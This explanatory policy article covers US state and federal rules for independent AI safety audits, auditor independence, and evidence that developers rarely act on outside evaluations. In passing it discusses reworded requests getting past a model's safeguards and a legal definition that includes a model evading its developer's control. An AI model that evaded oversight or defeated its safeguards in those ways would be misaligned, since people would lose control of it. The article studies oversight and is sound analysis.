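California has begun to license auditors and keep a list of them, which Illinois does not do, but it does not require any developer to hire one. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants will have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

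SB 813 gives developers one incentive to commission an audit voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm from a company's AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A weak standard could therefore help a careless company defend itself, so the working groups' choices matter even while audits remain optional.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls needed for compliance with state law unless they register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least 10 years. Their reports must describe anything within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access, so readers could tell whether an auditor had tested a control or only read about it.

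Applicants to the register provide information about their services and methods but do not have to pass an examination, so registration is not a licence. The agency may investigate after receiving a complaint but has no duty to inspect auditors' work routinely. Licensed accountants can satisfy several of the requirements by following their own profession's rules.

Virginia has gone less far. The text of HB 797 in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a commission to evaluate whether a framework for verifiers is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes the bill more strongly, as directing the commission to recommend legislation on licensing. A state budget amendment, the Virginia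 General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the work.

Congress might eventually replace this patchwork. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft that would have the federal government license and oversee verifiers and require large developers to hire them. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the state's law by complying with a federal one that the state has recognised, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

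### The White House accord

The most immediate deadlines come from a voluntary accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) agreed to monitor risks, establish internal controls and have outsiders assess whether those controls work.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to hold an independent board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

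A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the company must hire the auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would use as criteria. Hiring the auditor early could help if the auditor points out that a proposed standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work.

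Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and disclose their commercial relationships before they begin.

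### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures that reduce the danger, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and measures. It must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but the Act does not name any. An auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company has kept commitments that it wrote itself.

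Suppose a developer's framework contains this rule:

> We will not release a model that could give expert-level help with biological weapons unless its safeguards block at least 95 per cent of harmful test requests.

The developer sends its new model 1,000 such requests, and the safeguards block 960. A senior manager with the authority to stop the release approves it. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test before the release, on the version it released, and that the log contains 960 blocked requests. Under this rule, the developer has complied.

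The safeguards may still be inadequate. If each reworded request has an independent 4 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has a 56 per cent chance of receiving at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.96²⁰). The real risk might be lower if the company closes the account after a few attempts, or if one answer is of little use. It might be higher if attackers are more skilled than the people who wrote the test. An auditor would have to investigate these questions to judge whether 95 per cent is a sensible threshold, and the Illinois Act does not clearly require that.

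A compliance audit can favour the less careful company. If a rival promises to block 99 per cent of harmful requests and blocks 98 per cent, it has broken its framework, even though its safeguards let through half as many harmful requests as the first developer's. The rival could comply next year by lowering its promise to 95 per cent, but the Act would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

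The Act does give auditors some ways to address whether safeguards are adequate. A framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release, so an auditor can check that the review took place. The audited section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer in the example advertised that its model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", an auditor might have to assess whether the test supported that claim. However, the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cautious company could avoid that assessment by claiming less.

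It makes sense to start with compliance because an auditor can check a promise against records, whereas judging whether a framework is adequate requires a standard that experts have not agreed on. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, reports in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise. If every auditor applied a personal view of acceptable risk, companies would have another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

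According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 included two sets of standards, minimum compliance standards for checking whether a system meets the law and advanced safety standards for checking whether it goes substantially further. The enacted version drops this division but defines a verification organisation by its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the measures for that assessment, so the agency could still approve auditors who examine adequacy.

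Until then, publishing the framework allows some outside scrutiny of the company's rules. An auditor can verify that the company follows its 95 per cent rule, and independent researchers can argue publicly that the rule is too weak. This fails if the company leaves the figure out of the framework or removes it from the published copy.

### Harms that fall outside the audit

The Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

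Most of the ethical concerns in ordinary AI audits fall outside that definition of catastrophic risk. A model could rate qualified Black applicants below equally qualified White ones at a thousand companies, or reveal patients' medical records to anyone who asked, without creating a catastrophic risk. If 60 people harmed themselves after separate conversations with a chatbot, those conversations would probably not count as a single incident, and the chatbot would not have done any of the three things on the list.

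A narrow scope lets auditors examine a few severe risks in depth. The Act leaves duties under other laws in place, but those laws may not require an audit. New York City's hiring audits, for example, don't examine the model behind a hiring tool or how it handles personal data.

A hospital choosing a model might wrongly assume that a clean safety audit covered discrimination. The auditor could prevent this by listing the excluded harms on the first page. Neither Illinois nor California explicitly requires such a list, although auditors in California must state the scope of their work.

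### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let developers pay their auditors. Defenders usually argue that financial auditing works the same way, and that auditors protect their reputations because a scandal can ruin them. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after fraud at its client Enron, an energy company, came to light. But the example also supports critics, because Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having a great deal to lose.

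Banning payment by results removes the most direct incentive for an auditor to be lenient, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be, and the developer can choose a different firm each year. Suppose five audit firms each have an independent 70 per cent chance of reporting a borderline breach. The chance that at least one would not report it is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), and a developer that learned the firms' views in advance could hire that firm.

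California's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than those of Illinois. A registered auditor may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate. Someone who worked on the subject of the audit at the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way.

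*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they assessed. The study could trace only disclosed relationships, and funding by a developer does not prove that an evaluator softened its findings.

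The supply of auditors is also small. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to exclude many candidates, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Strict conflict-of-interest rules will shrink the pool further. A developer that can find only two qualified firms may have little choice, but those firms may find it easier to refuse the developer's unreasonable terms.

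### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable.

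The AI auditor Maurice Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive". He expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

This objection conflicts with another of Chiodo's points. He argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who work beside the engineers can learn whom to ask and notice when a written procedure differs from what the staff do. An auditor who visits once a year keeps more distance but may see only what the company has prepared. A compromise would be to rotate evaluators between companies and have colleagues who never work on site review their conclusions, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how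 the company works.

The dispute over redaction is harder to settle. Chiodo thinks a proposal that begins by reserving the right to withhold material has already failed on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions, whatever the stated grounds. Amodei's rule against hiding unfavourable findings addresses part of this, but a finding can be both unfavourable and security-sensitive. For example, an evaluator might report that a certain phrasing defeats the model's safeguards in 30 per cent of attempts. Publishing the phrasing would help attackers much more than publishing the 30 per cent figure, which is the part the public most needs.

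A regulator, or a panel with security clearance, could read the full report and reject redactions that go too far. Illinois has not arranged this. Its officials have an explicit right only to the redacted version, so they would have to judge a redaction from the developer's description of it. The evaluators could also publish the number of findings the company had shortened, without revealing their content.

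### Other ways to secure independence

The developer could keep paying for the audit but lose the right to choose the auditor. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic itself has proposed a similar system, which would rate evaluators and assign them to developers to prevent "evaluator shopping". Assigning auditors would remove the incentive in the example of the five firms, as long as the body assigning them was independent of the developers.

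With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and a separate body would hire the auditors, so no single company could threaten to take its business elsewhere. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and legislators could adapt that charge to pay for audits. But the auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, and companies could lobby together for a smaller fund or a friendlier body to run it.

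Public inspectors would not depend on fees. The European Commission's power to evaluate models and appoint its own experts is close to this option. Inspectors with legal powers could demand the full evidence and act on what they found. But there might be too few of them, or their salaries might be too low to attract experts, and a government might direct them for political reasons. Public bodies can also miss problems, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows.

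An overseer of auditors would leave audits to private firms but inspect samples of their work, as the PCAOB does for the auditors of listed companies. It could penalise a firm that had approved a company without testing anything, but it would need the firm's working papers. California's rule that auditors keep their evidence for 10 years would help, but the Illinois provision that lets developers restrict copying and note-taking could leave an overseer with little to inspect.

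These options address different weaknesses, so legislators could combine them. Assigned auditors with an overseer seem like a practical first step because they need fewer public employees than a full inspectorate. But none of these options makes a company act on an independent auditor's findings.

### What companies did after outside evaluations

The best available evidence on that question is discouraging. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports covered March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

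The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public statement in which the company attributed a specific and proportionate measure to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

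The researchers found no such statement for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Governments responded only slightly more often. They documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have addressed some of the 154 findings behind the 86 per cent figure, either by fixing a fault quietly or by announcing a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. If they had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many they fixed. Classifying the findings and responses also required judgement, and Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny.

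Most of this work also differed from the audits that Illinois will require, since evaluators who publish findings usually have no authority to demand an answer. The Illinois Act only partly fixes this. The auditor's report must include any applicable recommendations on compliance, and the developer must publish the report, but the Act does not require a reply. A company risks a penalty if it continues to break its own framework, but it can keep a weak framework even if the auditor volunteers that it is weak.

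The White House accord covers the follow-up to an assessment in more detail. According to Desai, internal teams are to deal with the risks that assessors identify, while a board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. These commitments are voluntary, and the December timetable sets no deadline for fixing a fault.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, remediation, verification and follow-up. In an AI audit, the developer might have 60 days to answer each finding by describing a fix, giving a date for one or explaining why it disagrees. The auditor would then test the fix and publish the result. If the safeguards in the earlier example let through 4 per cent of harmful requests and the company said it had halved that rate, the auditor could check by repeating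 the test with new requests.
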